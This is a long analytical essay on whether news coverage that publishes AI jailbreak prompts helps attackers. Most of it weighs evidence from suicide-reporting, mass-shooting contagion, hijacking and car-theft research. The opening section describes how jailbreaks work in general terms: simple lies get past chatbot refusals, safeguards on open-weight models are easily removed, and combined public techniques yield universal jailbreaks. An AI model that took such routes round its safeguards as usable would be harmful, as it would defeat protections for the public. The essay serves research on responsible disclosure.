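A company can fairly easily block the exact text of a known prompt (level 5), but a reader who understands the method behind it (level 4) can write a new version. A newspaper that withholds the prompt but explains in detail how it works may therefore be revealing the part that stays useful for longer.

### Is it all available already?

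People who publish jailbreaks often argue that publication adds nothing because the techniques and the dangerous facts are already public. Much of this is true. Talos' hackers needed only simple lies. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, so devising one may take little special skill. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model has also become much easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told the New York Times that this was very complicated a year earlier and that people can now do it from a phone. A model stripped of its safeguards may still be less capable than the best hosted ones.

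But a jailbreak's general strategy can be "already available" when its exact prompts are not. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the researcher told no company before publishing because the general strategies were already widely documented. The researcher withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers without adding much to the research. This is a reasonable distinction, though it leaves the companies to find the particular weaknesses themselves.

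If only two or three in a hundred attempts with community prompts succeed, a story also helps attackers by identifying a prompt that works, as NBC's would have done. Combining known techniques takes work too. One of the two writers, Barton-Cooper or Gleave, took part in research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Unskilled attackers would gain the most from seeing a finished jailbreak.

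Some people do seem to need that kind of help. If the Telegram sellers have customers, those customers would rather pay for a prompt than find or write one. Boko Haram's commanders needed lessons, and sometimes further help when a chatbot refused. A published prompt that works could replace a teacher or a supplier for people like these. No one has counted how many such people there are, and some buyers may be paying only for convenience.

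The argument about dangerous facts has a similar gap. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) points out that extremists have historically lacked the ability to carry out mass-casualty attacks more than the motivation. Much technical information was online for much of that history, so access to facts was evidently not enough. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol study supports this, although writing a feasible protocol is still far from carrying it out.

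The strength of the argument that similar jailbreaks are already available depends mostly on how good the safeguards are, so it will weaken as they improve. Printing another simple lie changes very little if simple lies already work. But if only experts can find a jailbreak, and only after hours of work, printing it gives everyone else something they could not have made. Creo and colleagues warn that academics who disclose attacks much more sophisticated than those in circulation could enable widespread harm before defences catch up.

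### The missing before-and-after study

No study seems to have compared misuse before and after press coverage of a jailbreak. Forum data like Shen and colleagues' could show whether people reposted a prompt more often after a news story, but not what they did with it.

A proper study would need an AI company's records. For each jailbreak, researchers would count the daily attempts that used the published prompt or a close rewording, starting some months before the story appeared. They would also need to know what users asked for, how often the model complied, and when the company changed its safeguards. Otherwise, they could conclude that nobody wanted to use a prompt when it had stopped working a day after publication.

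Reporters tend to notice jailbreaks that are already becoming popular, so a rise in use after a story might have happened without it. Researchers could partly correct for this by recording when each prompt first appeared on forums, and by comparing jailbreaks that newspapers printed with similar ones they described but didn't print. They would also have to separate harmful requests from those of the many readers who would try a famous prompt out of curiosity. Serious attacks are too rare to count, so researchers would realistically have to count the harmful answers users obtained. That count would leave out misuse of open-weight models on private computers.

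A smaller experiment would not need any company's records. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks. Researchers could repeat the study with current models and harmless stand-in questions, giving half of the participants a published prompt and the other half only a search engine. The difference in success rates would show how much the published prompt helps people who would struggle to write their own.

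## What does research on suicide coverage show about describing a method?

Nobody has compared misuse before and after press coverage of a jailbreak, but suicide researchers have made that kind of comparison since 1974. That year the American sociologist David Phillips showed that suicides rose after the New York Times ran stories about them. He called this the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel that people blamed for a wave of suicides imitating its hero's. Most later research supports his finding, at least for suicides of famous people. Deaths by the same method tend to rise the most, which is the main reason guidelines advise against including the method. But few studies compare stories that describe a method with stories that don't, so the evidence for this advice is thinner than the size of the literature suggests.

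### The main estimates

The most thorough summary is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) found 31 studies that counted suicides before and after news coverage of real cases, with a follow-up of two months or less. Of these, 22 dealt with celebrities and nine with coverage of suicide in general. Twenty of the 31 used an interrupted time series, in which researchers use the usual trend in suicides to estimate how many would have happened without the coverage, then compare that estimate with the actual count.

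The team rated every study for risk of bias and found none to be low-risk. It discarded three with critical problems and used 11 with serious problems only in a secondary check. The main results rest on the remaining 20, all at moderate risk.

| What the media covered | Deaths counted | Studies | Change | 95% confidence interval | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 13% rise | 8% to 18% rise | 28 days |
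| A celebrity's suicide, including the method | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 30% rise | 18% to 44% rise | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | All suicides | 5 | 0.2% rise | 0.3% fall to 0.8% rise | 1 day |

The 30% figure compares deaths by the celebrity's method before and after the coverage. The researchers had no comparison group of celebrity deaths in which the press left the method out. An editor therefore can't use the figure to estimate how many deaths would follow a story that omitted the method, or how many more would follow one that included it.

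Details about the method could explain only some of the extra deaths. Suppose a country normally has 1,000 suicides a month, 300 of them by the method a celebrity used. A 30% rise in those 300 adds 90 deaths, while a 13% rise in the total adds 130, so 40 of the extra deaths would be by other methods. This is only a rough illustration, because the two percentages come from partly different studies.

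The 13% figure may be somewhat too high. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, and their pattern suggested that some studies that found no effect were never published. The figure fell to 10% when the team either added the studies with serious problems or dropped two of the three studies about the actor Robin Williams. The 30% figure held up better, showing no clear sign of missing studies and rising to 32% in the side check.

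The result for general coverage is an average across very different stories, some of which may have helped people. None of the 31 studies sorted stories by how well they followed reporting guidelines. The average could therefore look reassuring even if an ordinary local story that describes a method is harmful.

### Day-by-day evidence from South Korea

Most of the pooled studies used weekly or monthly counts, or added daily counts together, which makes it harder to rule out other events as the cause of a rise. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) analysed daily suicides in South Korea from 2005 to 2018, around the deaths of 13 celebrities. Suicides were 16.4% higher than expected on the day after a death. The paper's summary highlights this figure, although it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The evidence is much stronger for the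 average rise over ten days, which was 19.3%. Over 40 days, the average rise was 14.1%.

Ha and Yang also found that suicides did not rise after ten other celebrities died from illness or accidents, so sadness about a famous person's death was apparently not enough to cause an increase. The effect disappeared when they analyzed the data as if the celebrities' suicides had happened 30, 60 or 90 days later. Leaving out any one of the 13 celebrities made little difference to the results.

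Nine of the celebrities used the same method. Suicides by that method rose by an average of 42.9% over ten days, while suicides by other methods did not rise significantly. The method already accounted for about half of South Korean suicides, so a rise of that size would add roughly 22% to the total. That is close to the 19.3% rise that Ha and Yang measured for all 13 celebrity deaths, which suggests that people were not simply switching from other methods. Because the method was already so common, the coverage can't have taught many people anything new about how to die. More likely, it reminded people of a familiar method or led them to copy someone they admired.

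These results apply to heavily covered deaths, because Ha and Yang included only celebrities whose suicides had more than 300 online news articles. Fu and Chan (2013) worried that researchers tend to pick deaths already known for their aftermath, so for *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* they searched major South Korean media for every entertainer's suicide from 2003 to 2009. They grouped the 13 they found into 11 incidents, and only three incidents were followed by a significant rise in suicides. The largest was a week in which three entertainers died, and an estimated 149 extra deaths followed that week.

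Light coverage probably explains some of the other eight. But Fu and Chan found no clear rise after one actress's death, even though it drew more than 2,500 stories within a week. Their weekly counts could easily have missed a small increase.

### Robin Williams and other null results

The press around the world heavily covered Robin Williams's death in August 2014. Researchers in the United States, Canada and Australia each found roughly 10% more suicides than expected in the months that followed. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, did the same kind of analysis for those two countries. They counted 2,051 suicides from August to December, against an expected 1,949, an excess of about 5% that could easily be due to chance.

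Williams may have been less famous in Britain, where his film *Mrs Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per person, compared with $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British papers may have been more restrained, although British journalists criticised each other at the time for breaking the guidelines. Middle-aged men may also have had better access to help. Pitman and colleagues could not choose between these explanations because they had no analysis of what British papers had printed. They also had no breakdown of deaths by method, so their result provides little evidence about the effect of describing a method.

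*The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 98 original studies of news and fiction. Of these, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found none, nine were mixed and four found a protective effect. Counting papers is crude, since a study of one city counts as much as a study of a whole country. Still, about one study in six found no effect, so a rise in suicides is evidently not automatic. An earlier review by the sociologist Steven Stack reported an apparent harmful effect in only 36% of findings, but it did not take study quality into account.

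### Can before-and-after studies show a cause?

The best evidence that coverage causes suicides is a detailed pattern that a change in the economy or the weather is unlikely to produce. In South Korea, suicides rose within days of a celebrity's suicide but not after other celebrity deaths, rose more after heavier coverage, and rose mainly by the method the celebrity had used. Researchers in Austria also found that the more widely a newspaper circulated, the more imitative suicides there were.

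The evidence still has large gaps. Researchers count deaths across a whole population and usually don't know whether the people who died had seen any coverage. They also can't easily separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the event, because almost everyone in a country hears about a famous person's suicide within a day, and many hear it from friends. Nobody could ethically assign people at random to read harmful stories and then count deaths.

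The effect of one sentence about a method is even harder to isolate. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite earlier studies that compared stories by their content and found that suicides were particularly likely to rise after stories that described methods, presented suicide as inevitable or repeated myths about it. But a sensational story may well do all three, so a researcher who sees more deaths after it can't easily tell which part was responsible.

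There is good reason to believe that heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide leads to more deaths, and fairly good reason to believe that it draws people towards the same method. We know little about how many lives a newspaper would save by leaving out the method and changing nothing else.

### A shift between methods or more deaths?

A rise in suicides by one method does not necessarily mean more suicides overall, because some of those people might have died by another method anyway. Researchers also have to look at the total to distinguish a shift between methods from additional deaths. A shift can still lead to more deaths if the new method is more often fatal.

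The standard example is a best-selling 1991 book that recommended particular suicide methods to people with terminal illnesses. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City before and after its publication. Deaths by one recommended method rose substantially in the following year, but neither deaths by other methods nor the overall suicide rate changed significantly. Some people therefore appear to have switched to the recommended method.

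The national figures show why this conclusion is shaky. In a 1994 follow-up study of the whole United States, deaths by that method rose 30.8%, from 334 in 1990 to 437 in 1991. Deaths by another method from the book rose 5.4%, from 3,143 to 3,314. About 30,000 Americans died by suicide each year at the time, so the 103 extra deaths by the first method were about a third of one per cent of the total. The total varies by more than that from year to year, so an unchanged total could not show whether those 103 people would have died anyway. Some of them may have been terminally ill and already determined to end their lives, which would make a switch of method more plausible for them than for newspaper readers in general.

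The size of the measured effect can also depend on which periods are compared. Kim, Park and colleagues (2013), in *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides*, studied the death of a former South Korean president in May 2009. Suicides by the method he used rose from 112 in the three weeks before his death to 180 in the three weeks after. Total suicides rose only from 1,179 to 1,236, which could be chance. But when the researchers compared the weeks after his death with a three-year period and adjusted for season, weather and unemployment, they found that total suicides were higher for four weeks and that suicides by other methods rose too. Suicides in South Korea are more common in spring than in winter, so the weeks just before his death were probably a poor baseline.

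### When the method is new

The 2020 meta-analysis excluded newly emerging methods, which it defined as those that accounted for less than 5% of suicides before the coverage. It did so because a very small starting number inflates percentage increases, and because studies of new methods usually cover longer periods. The 30% figure therefore applies to methods people already knew about, and leaves out the cases in which readers could learn the most from a news story.

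The best-documented case started in Hong Kong in November 1998, when the media widely reported a suicide by a method that hardly anyone there had used. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) used death records to trace the method's spread. Hong Kong had one such death in 1997, 21 in 1998, 149 in 1999 and 325 in 2003, a quarter of all suicides that year. Taiwan had 13 in 1995. Its numbers began to climb steeply after 2000 and reached 1,576 in 2006, or 31% of suicides. Japan's rise began after 2002 and South Korea's after 2007. Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had no marked rise, though their records are less reliable. The official category used for these counts also includes a few similar methods, but in Hong Kong and Taiwan most of the deaths in it were by this one.

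Survivors' accounts link the spread to the news. A geographical study of the epidemic in Taiwan cites interviews in Hong Kong in which nearly all survivors had learnt of the method from newspapers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) note that in another interview study, in Taiwan, 87% of survivors said media reporting had contributed to their choice. These accounts are more direct evidence than population counts because they come from the people involved. However, they leave out everyone who died, and survivors may not remember accurately what influenced them in a crisis. The early reports had also glamorised the first death, so readers got an attractive picture of the method along with the information.

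Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011), in *Suicide epidemics*, looked at three periods in which a new method became popular. To show whether total suicides rose, the table gives the number per 100,000 people aged 15 and over at the start and end of each period.

| Place and period | New method | All other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | 0.9 to 6.0 | 14.0 to 11.8 | 14.9 to 17.8 |
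| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | 0.8 to 3.1 | 8.8 to 6.5 | 9.6 to 9.6 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | 0.3 to 7.6 | 14.5 to 16.6 | 14.8 to 24.2 |

From 1919 to 1935, a fall in other methods offset less than half of the increase in the new one. From 1975 to 1992, the fall matched the increase, so the total did not change, but that total combined a 23% rise among men with a 46% fall among women, who rarely used the new method. Women's suicides were evidently falling for other reasons, so the total doesn't show whether men switched methods. Little is known about how the press covered either new method, so these cases are better evidence about new methods than about journalism.

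Taiwan had the largest rise, and deaths by other methods did not decline. But its suicide rate had been climbing since 1992, years before the new method arrived, and there was a recession during the epidemic. Deaths by other methods had levelled off in 1997, two years before the new method took hold. Thomas and colleagues think this makes a pure shift from other methods less likely, though they can't exclude it. For a rough estimate, they assumed that 30% of the deaths would not have happened if the method had stayed obscure, which comes to about 205 a year in Taiwan. The 30% is an informed guess, based on the fall in suicides after Britain made a common method less lethal.

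Hong Kong and Japan provide further evidence that the new method led to additional deaths. In Chang and colleagues' figures for Hong Kong, deaths by other methods fell slowly and steadily from 1995 to 2011, with no sharper drop when the new method appeared. According to a study of attitudes to the method in Taiwan, it raised Japan's overall suicide rate among people aged 25 to 44 by more than 10%, with no apparent fall in other methods. Some people probably did switch from other methods, but that doesn't seem to account for most of the increase.

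### Why coverage might have this effect

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues discuss three ways coverage might lead to more suicides. Readers may identify with the person who died, extensive coverage may make suicide seem a more normal response to trouble, or the story may teach readers about a method or bring one to mind. Only the last depends on describing the method, so the benefit of leaving it out would vary with which mechanism is at work.

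Coverage seems to have more effect when people admire or resemble the person who died, which is what we would expect if identification matters. Suicides rose by 17% after the deaths of entertainers but by 8% after those of other celebrities. In South Korea, women reacted much more strongly to the suicides of female celebrities than to those of men. But someone who identifies with a celebrity may also copy the method, even if everybody already knew about it. A rise in suicides by the same method is therefore weaker evidence that information about the method matters than it first appears.

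Normalisation should raise suicides by all methods, and raise them more when there is more coverage. Its effect is hard to separate from that of identification because the most admired celebrities also get the most coverage. Ha and Yang's finding that only one method rose significantly is some evidence against normalisation, at least as the main explanation in South Korea.

New methods provide the best test of whether information about a method affects its use, because people can't use a method they have never heard of. Consistent with this, *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) summarises earlier research in which news reports seemed to increase deaths by new methods, but apparently not by familiar ones unless a celebrity had used them. Identification with a celebrity can't explain why the methods recommended in the 1991 book became more common, because no celebrity's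 death was involved. But the book also presented suicide as a reasonable choice for some people, so normalisation could have played a part.

In the week after a British television drama showed a suicide attempt, hospitals treated 17% more cases of the same general kind. Domaradzki reports that when a study asked patients about the programme, 20% said it had influenced their decision to make an attempt, and 17% said it had influenced their choice of means. The programme seems to have affected both decisions, so leaving out the specifics might have prevented only some of the harm.

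### Stories about coping

Coverage can also help. In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues introduced the term "Papageno effect" for a fall in suicidal behaviour after stories about people who get through a crisis. The effect is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself when three boys persuade him not to.

Researchers can test the benefits of hopeful coverage more directly than they can test harm, because it is ethical to show people a hopeful article. Their randomised trials usually measure suicidal thoughts, since deaths are too rare to count in a trial. Outside these trials, a song by the American rapper Logic that had a crisis line's phone number as its title led to a substantial increase in calls to the line.

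The evidence on deaths is more limited. The four studies in Domaradzki's review that found a protective effect looked at newspaper strikes and new reporting guidelines, so they suggest that less coverage or more careful coverage helps, but they don't show that hopeful stories do. Even so, a story about recovery can tell readers a lot about suicide without describing a method, so it is easy to recommend.

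### Do reporting guidelines work?

The best-known success is from Vienna. During the 1980s the city's newspapers ran dramatic stories about suicides on its new subway. In 1987 the Austrian suicide prevention association issued guidelines for journalists. Papers then toned down their stories or stopped printing them, and subway suicides fell sharply within months. But the numbers in one subway system are small, and a fall there doesn't show whether people used other methods instead.

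A later evaluation covered all of Austria, with about 17 years of suicide figures before the guidelines and 18 after. The effect was clearest in regions where the press cooperated most closely, according to Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*. A national decline alone would be weak evidence, because so much else changes in 35 years, but better health care or a stronger economy could explain the regional pattern only if those improvements occurred in the same regions.

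Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies, some of them their own, from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, stories were 33% more likely to follow the advice against describing the method (95% confidence interval 15% to 53%, from 12 studies). For example, if 30 stories in 100 had left it out before, about 40 would do so afterwards. So guidelines seem to change what journalists print about methods, although many stories still describe them. There was no clear improvement in whether stories named the location or in how prominently papers placed the stories.

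Only three studies measured deaths. Together they found 3% fewer suicides after the guidelines, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise, and their results disagreed so much that the average means little. Austria had the largest fall, and Canada did less well, partly because some journalists there opposed the guidelines. The more recent Canadian evaluation compared 2010–2018 with 2019–2021, and most of the later period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. In South Korea, Ha and Yang found a smaller rise in suicides after celebrity suicides once the government had issued new guidelines in 2013. The guidelines may have helped, but different celebrities died in the two periods.

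The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention published the current international guidance in 2023. They tell journalists "Do not describe the method used" and, in a separate recommendation, not to name the location or give details about it. They also advise particular caution when reporting on celebrities, warn against sensational headlines and details from suicide notes, and encourage stories about coping. Their first recommendation is to say where people can get help. In the United States and Canada, anyone in crisis can call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123.

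The advice on methods is stricter than the evidence on deaths alone would justify, but it is still reasonable because a mistake could lead to a death. Readers rarely need the method to understand what happened, so an editor loses little by following the advice, even if the benefit turns out to be small. Scotti Requena and colleagues similarly argue that guidelines are unlikely to do harm.

In most countries this guidance is voluntary, though some press codes include parts of it. New Zealand law goes further and bars the media from reporting the method of a suspected suicide, or details that suggest it, unless the chief coroner grants an exemption. The law might be especially useful to study because it singles out the method and leaves journalists free to report much of the rest. But none of the 15 studies that Scotti Requena and colleagues found came from New Zealand, so their review can't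 show whether a legal ban works better than voluntary guidance.

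## What does research on coverage of mass violence and crime show?

Research on mass shootings is much less settled than research on suicide. Even in the United States, only a few public massacres a year dominate the news, and researchers disagree about whether coverage of one leads to another. Hardly any have studied what the coverage revealed about the attacker's methods. The clearest examples of a method spreading come from other crimes, such as aircraft hijacking and car theft.

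### Attempts to measure contagion

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano et al., 2015) studied whether attacks cluster in time. *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (Jetter and Walker, 2018) tested whether television news causes more shootings, and *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022) repeated the test with different data. By contrast, *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox, Sanders et al., 2021) found little short-term effect.

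| Study | US attacks counted | News measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | 176 mass killings with guns, 2006–2013 | None | Each led to 0.30 more (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56) |
| Towers and colleagues | 188 school shootings, 1998–2013 | None | Each led to 0.22 more (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Jetter and Walker, 2018 | 912 shootings with at least four people shot, 2013–2016 | ABC's evening news | Coverage could explain 55% of shootings |
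| Jetter and Walker, 2022 | Mass shootings on 265 days, 2006–2017 | ABC's evening news | One standard deviation more coverage raised shootings by 73% of a standard deviation |
| Fox and colleagues | Mass shootings, public ones separately, 2000–2018 | 16 newspapers, a news agency and network television | Little short-term effect of coverage on public shootings |

Towers and colleagues assumed that attacks have a background rate, which can change over the years, and that each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. This increase is largest at first and then fades, lasting 13 days on average. With 176 gun killings in eight years, the chance of one on any given day was about 6%. Their estimate implies that an attack adds roughly two percentage points to that chance on the following day. This model fitted the data significantly better than one without contagion.

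The study's main weakness is that it did not measure news coverage. The researchers state that they tested for contagion "by whatever means". They also found that attacks close together in time were not especially close together on the map. We would expect this if national news were responsible, but also if the cause were any other nationwide influence that comes and goes within weeks.

The researchers found no significant contagion for shootings that killed three people or fewer, and suggested that these may be less sensational. However, the estimate for those shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for the mass killings, but with a confidence interval too wide to rule out zero. So the data don't show that less publicised shootings are less contagious.

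Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found no contagion, as Diouane and Silver (2026) recount in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*. Towers replied that the difference came from how they had grouped the dates. According to The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, she and her colleagues also showed in 2018 that their model did well at predicting the pattern in several years of new data.

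Jetter and Walker (2018) tested whether news coverage of shootings leads to more shootings. Simply comparing the two can't answer this, because shootings also cause coverage. They therefore used natural disasters, which push other stories off the evening news. If fewer shootings follow when a distant heatwave or wildfire has crowded out shooting stories, the coverage itself probably matters. They found no link between coverage and later shootings with an ordinary regression, but a large one with the disaster method, lasting roughly four to ten days.

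The 55% figure is hard to believe. The shootings came from the Gun Violence Archive, which includes any incident with four or more people shot. According to *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (Fox, 2021), nearly half the incidents on that list involved no deaths, and most such shootings get little or no national attention. One evening news programme is unlikely to have caused over half of the shootings on the list. The method also depended heavily on a few extreme disasters. When Jetter and Walker left out the four days with the most disaster deaths, the link between disasters and shooting news fell below the strength economists usually require, although the estimated effect stayed large.

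*News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022) switches to a stricter list of shootings and to disasters in countries with close migration ties to the United States. A 2022 blog post with the same title reports that the disasters were 158 earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic eruptions, and that the effect faded after three to four weeks. This is a better test, but the effect is still surprisingly big. If we count shootings by the week, an increase of 73% of a standard deviation would roughly double the usual number.

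Fox and colleagues measured coverage in several kinds of media and modelled how shootings affected news coverage and how coverage affected later shootings. They separated public shootings with at least four deaths from family massacres, which get much less attention. Newspaper coverage rose sharply after a public shooting and faded over about two weeks, but the extra coverage had little effect on the number of shootings that followed. Their analysis seems to rule out strong short-term contagion, but there were too few attacks to rule out a weak effect. Fox acknowledges that attackers could have found inspiration on social media or years later.

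A special report from the US Office of Justice Programs goes further and states that there is "no evidence" that news coverage causes another mass shooting in the short term. That claim is too strong, because Jetter and Walker did find evidence, though there are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect they reported.

### Why rare attacks are hard to study

Random events cluster more than most people expect. If mass killings with guns happened at random, at the rate in Towers and colleagues' data, another would follow within 13 days more than half the time. Two attacks in the same fortnight are therefore not evidence of contagion by themselves, even if they look similar in news reports.

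Public massacres are rarer still. Fox's database lists 165 from 1976 to 2020, or fewer than four a year. At that rate, about four or five attacks in a decade would be followed by another within 13 days by coincidence. Researchers would have a reasonable chance of noticing if one attack in five led to another. If one in twenty did, that would add about two attacks in a decade, too few to distinguish from coincidence.

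Diouane and Silver analysed 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024 to see whether an attacker's survival or death influenced what happened to later attackers. Even with such a long series, their estimates were uncertain and depended on the years included. They estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered an average of 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.81. When they used only the years after 2000, the estimate fell to 0.23, and the typical delay before a triggered attack fell from 20 days to about four.

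Researchers can get more cases by using a broader definition, but then they include many shootings that few people heard about. The Gun Violence Archive lists 2,957 incidents in eight years. Most have little in common with the attacks that editors worry about, and a study that combines the two can find a pattern unrelated to news coverage.

Some imitation also takes much longer than two weeks. Diouane and Silver cite a study of attackers who had copied an earlier attacker. Nearly 80% of them struck more than a year after the attacker they copied, and the average gap was about eight years. Such delays are not surprising, because mass shootings usually take planning. Newspaper archives stay online for longer than eight years, but none of the studies in the table was designed to detect such a delay.

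### Guidelines about fame

The best-known guidelines for covering mass shootings mostly aim to limit the attacker's fame. No Notoriety is a campaign by Tom and Caren Teves, whose son died in the 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. It asks the media to use an attacker's name and picture sparingly, to refuse to publish attackers' self-serving statements and manifestos, and to give more attention to the victims. It makes an exception when the suspect is at large and the public needs to know who to look for.

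The criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis made a narrower proposal in their 2018 article "Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else". They wanted journalists to stop using the names and pictures of new and past attackers. Their last rule, as quoted on a 2019 page from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, lets journalists report everything else "in as much detail as desired". Read literally, this would include the weapons, the planning and how the attacker got into the building. That is almost the reverse of the advice on suicide, which tells reporters to leave out the method but doesn't forbid naming the person who died.

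The difference has practical reasons, since a rule about names is easy to follow and leaves reporters free to investigate the police response or the gun laws. Many journalists still dislike the rule. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) expressed doubt that readers would accept coverage that left attackers unnamed, and described a compromise from the magazine Mother Jones: use the name less, limit photos of the attacker's face, and never print photos that make the attacker look impressive.

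The evidence that fame motivates attackers comes mainly from what some of them wrote. The economists Jetter and Walker quote a 2007 attacker who expected to become famous, but their 2022 paper gives some reason to doubt that this motive is typical. Attackers didn't seem to avoid days when the Olympics or the Super Bowl would dominate the news, as someone who wanted the most attention might. Shootings were also more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest past attacks, which Jetter and Walker took as a sign of imitation. These are fairly weak tests of motive, since an attacker may never think about the sports calendar, and someone who chooses an anniversary may want to share in the earlier attacker's fame.

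Nobody seems to have measured whether attacks became less common after newsrooms adopted either set of guidelines. The effect would be very difficult to measure with so few attacks and so many newsrooms. The guidelines are still reasonable because readers usually lose little when a story mentions a name once instead of ten times.

### Methods and manifestos

There is very little direct evidence about the effects of leaving the method out of coverage of a mass shooting. Jetter and Walker measured the amount of coverage, not its content, as did Fox and colleagues. Suicide researchers could count later deaths by the method reported in the news, but most mass shooters use the same general method, so researchers would learn little from a similar count.

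Although it found no evidence of short-term contagion, the Office of Justice Programs report advises the media to avoid gratuitous details of an attacker's background and planning, sensational headlines, and frequent use of the attacker's photo. This advice is compatible with the finding because the report leaves long-term contagion as an open question and notes that some attackers study earlier shootings. The advice is a precaution, and the report does not estimate how many attacks it might prevent.

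The best evidence about manifestos comes from what individual attackers read and copied. About 22% of mass shooters leave a manifesto or similar document. The man who killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 had read the document that the Christchurch mosque attacker published in 2019, and copied parts of it into his own. The FBI then warned that wide circulation of the Buffalo attacker's writings and plans could lead to more copycats, The Trace reports. Cases like this are a good reason not to host or link to a complete document, but they are much weaker evidence against summarizing the motive, which readers may need to understand a racist attack. According to the National Press Foundation's *Guidance for Reporting on the Next Parkland or Sandy Hook*, Fox objects even to the word "manifesto" because he thinks it gives a rant too much importance.

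Publishing a manifesto has also helped to stop an attacker. In 1995 the Unabomber, who had been mailing bombs for 17 years, threatened to kill again if nobody published his essay. The Washington Post printed it that September with the support of the FBI, which hoped a reader would recognise the writing. The bomber's brother did, and police arrested the bomber the following April. This case was unusual, though, because nobody knew who the attacker was, whereas most mass shooters are dead or in custody by the time an editor sees what they wrote.

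Researchers also have to be careful about claims that one crime copied another. *When severe violence becomes a script* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) describes the 2002 trial of Andrea Yates, a Texas mother with a psychotic illness who had killed her children. An expert witness testified that a television drama had shown a similar crime shortly before the killings, and prosecutors suggested that she had followed it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed her conviction in 2005 because of the false testimony. A second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

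Mohiyeddini also summarises work by the criminologist Ray Surette, who concluded that offenders take instructions from the media more than motives. A minority of the prisoners he studied had tried a crime they had seen in the media, and they had usually copied the technique. He found such copying to be more common in theft and other crimes committed for gain than in violence that expresses anger or despair. A thief already has a motive and may lack only a technique. If Surette is right, withholding the method should matter most for crimes that many people would be willing to commit if they knew how.

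### Aircraft hijackings

Hijackers seized more than 130 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972. At first most wanted to go to Cuba, but later more demanded a ransom. The sociologist Robert Holden analysed these years in *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), using a model similar to the one Towers and colleagues later applied to shootings. He found that successful hijackings in the United States led to further attempts of the same type. A successful ransom hijacking, for example, led to more ransom attempts. He found no such effect from failed attempts or from hijackings abroad.

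Failed hijackings were also in the news, so publicity alone can't easily explain why only the successful ones had imitators. Would-be hijackers seem to have learned which plans worked. However, Holden did not compare detailed news reports with vague ones, so his results can't show how much imitation editors could have prevented by leaving out details. Imitators probably benefited most from knowing that a plan had succeeded, which no newspaper could reasonably have hidden.

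The best-known example is the man the press called D. B. Cooper, who escaped from an airliner by parachute with $200,000 in November 1971. About fifteen people tried something similar in 1972, and none got away with it for long. Regulators then required a device that stopped people from opening the rear stairs on that type of aircraft in flight. From January 1973, airlines also had to screen all passengers and their hand luggage, and hijackings in the United States fell steeply. An agreement with Cuba on prosecuting or returning hijackers followed that February, so screening may not explain the whole decline. Changes to aircraft, airports and the law made the method much less useful even though it was widely known.

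Both early and more recent research on terrorism also found some techniques to be contagious, according to *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts*.

### Kia and Hyundai thefts

The spread of a technique for stealing certain Kia and Hyundai cars is a more recent case, with unusually good figures. The cars lacked an immobiliser, an electronic lock that stops the engine from starting without the right key. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, 96% of other manufacturers' models in the United States had one as standard in the 2015 model year, compared with 26% of Hyundai and Kia models.

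Thefts surged in Milwaukee in 2021. In the summer of 2022, videos showing the technique spread widely on TikTok and other platforms, and thefts rose in many other cities. According to the institute, theft claims for Hyundai and Kia cars rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023, to about 11 per 1,000 insured vehicles. By February 2023 the US road safety regulator had linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

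The videos can't be the whole cause, because thieves in Milwaukee were using the technique before it became famous. Some of its later spread would probably have happened by word of mouth anyway. But a surge concentrated in cars with one weakness is hard to blame on the economy or a general rise in crime. Canada, by contrast, has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007, so people there could watch the same videos but had few cars to try the technique on.

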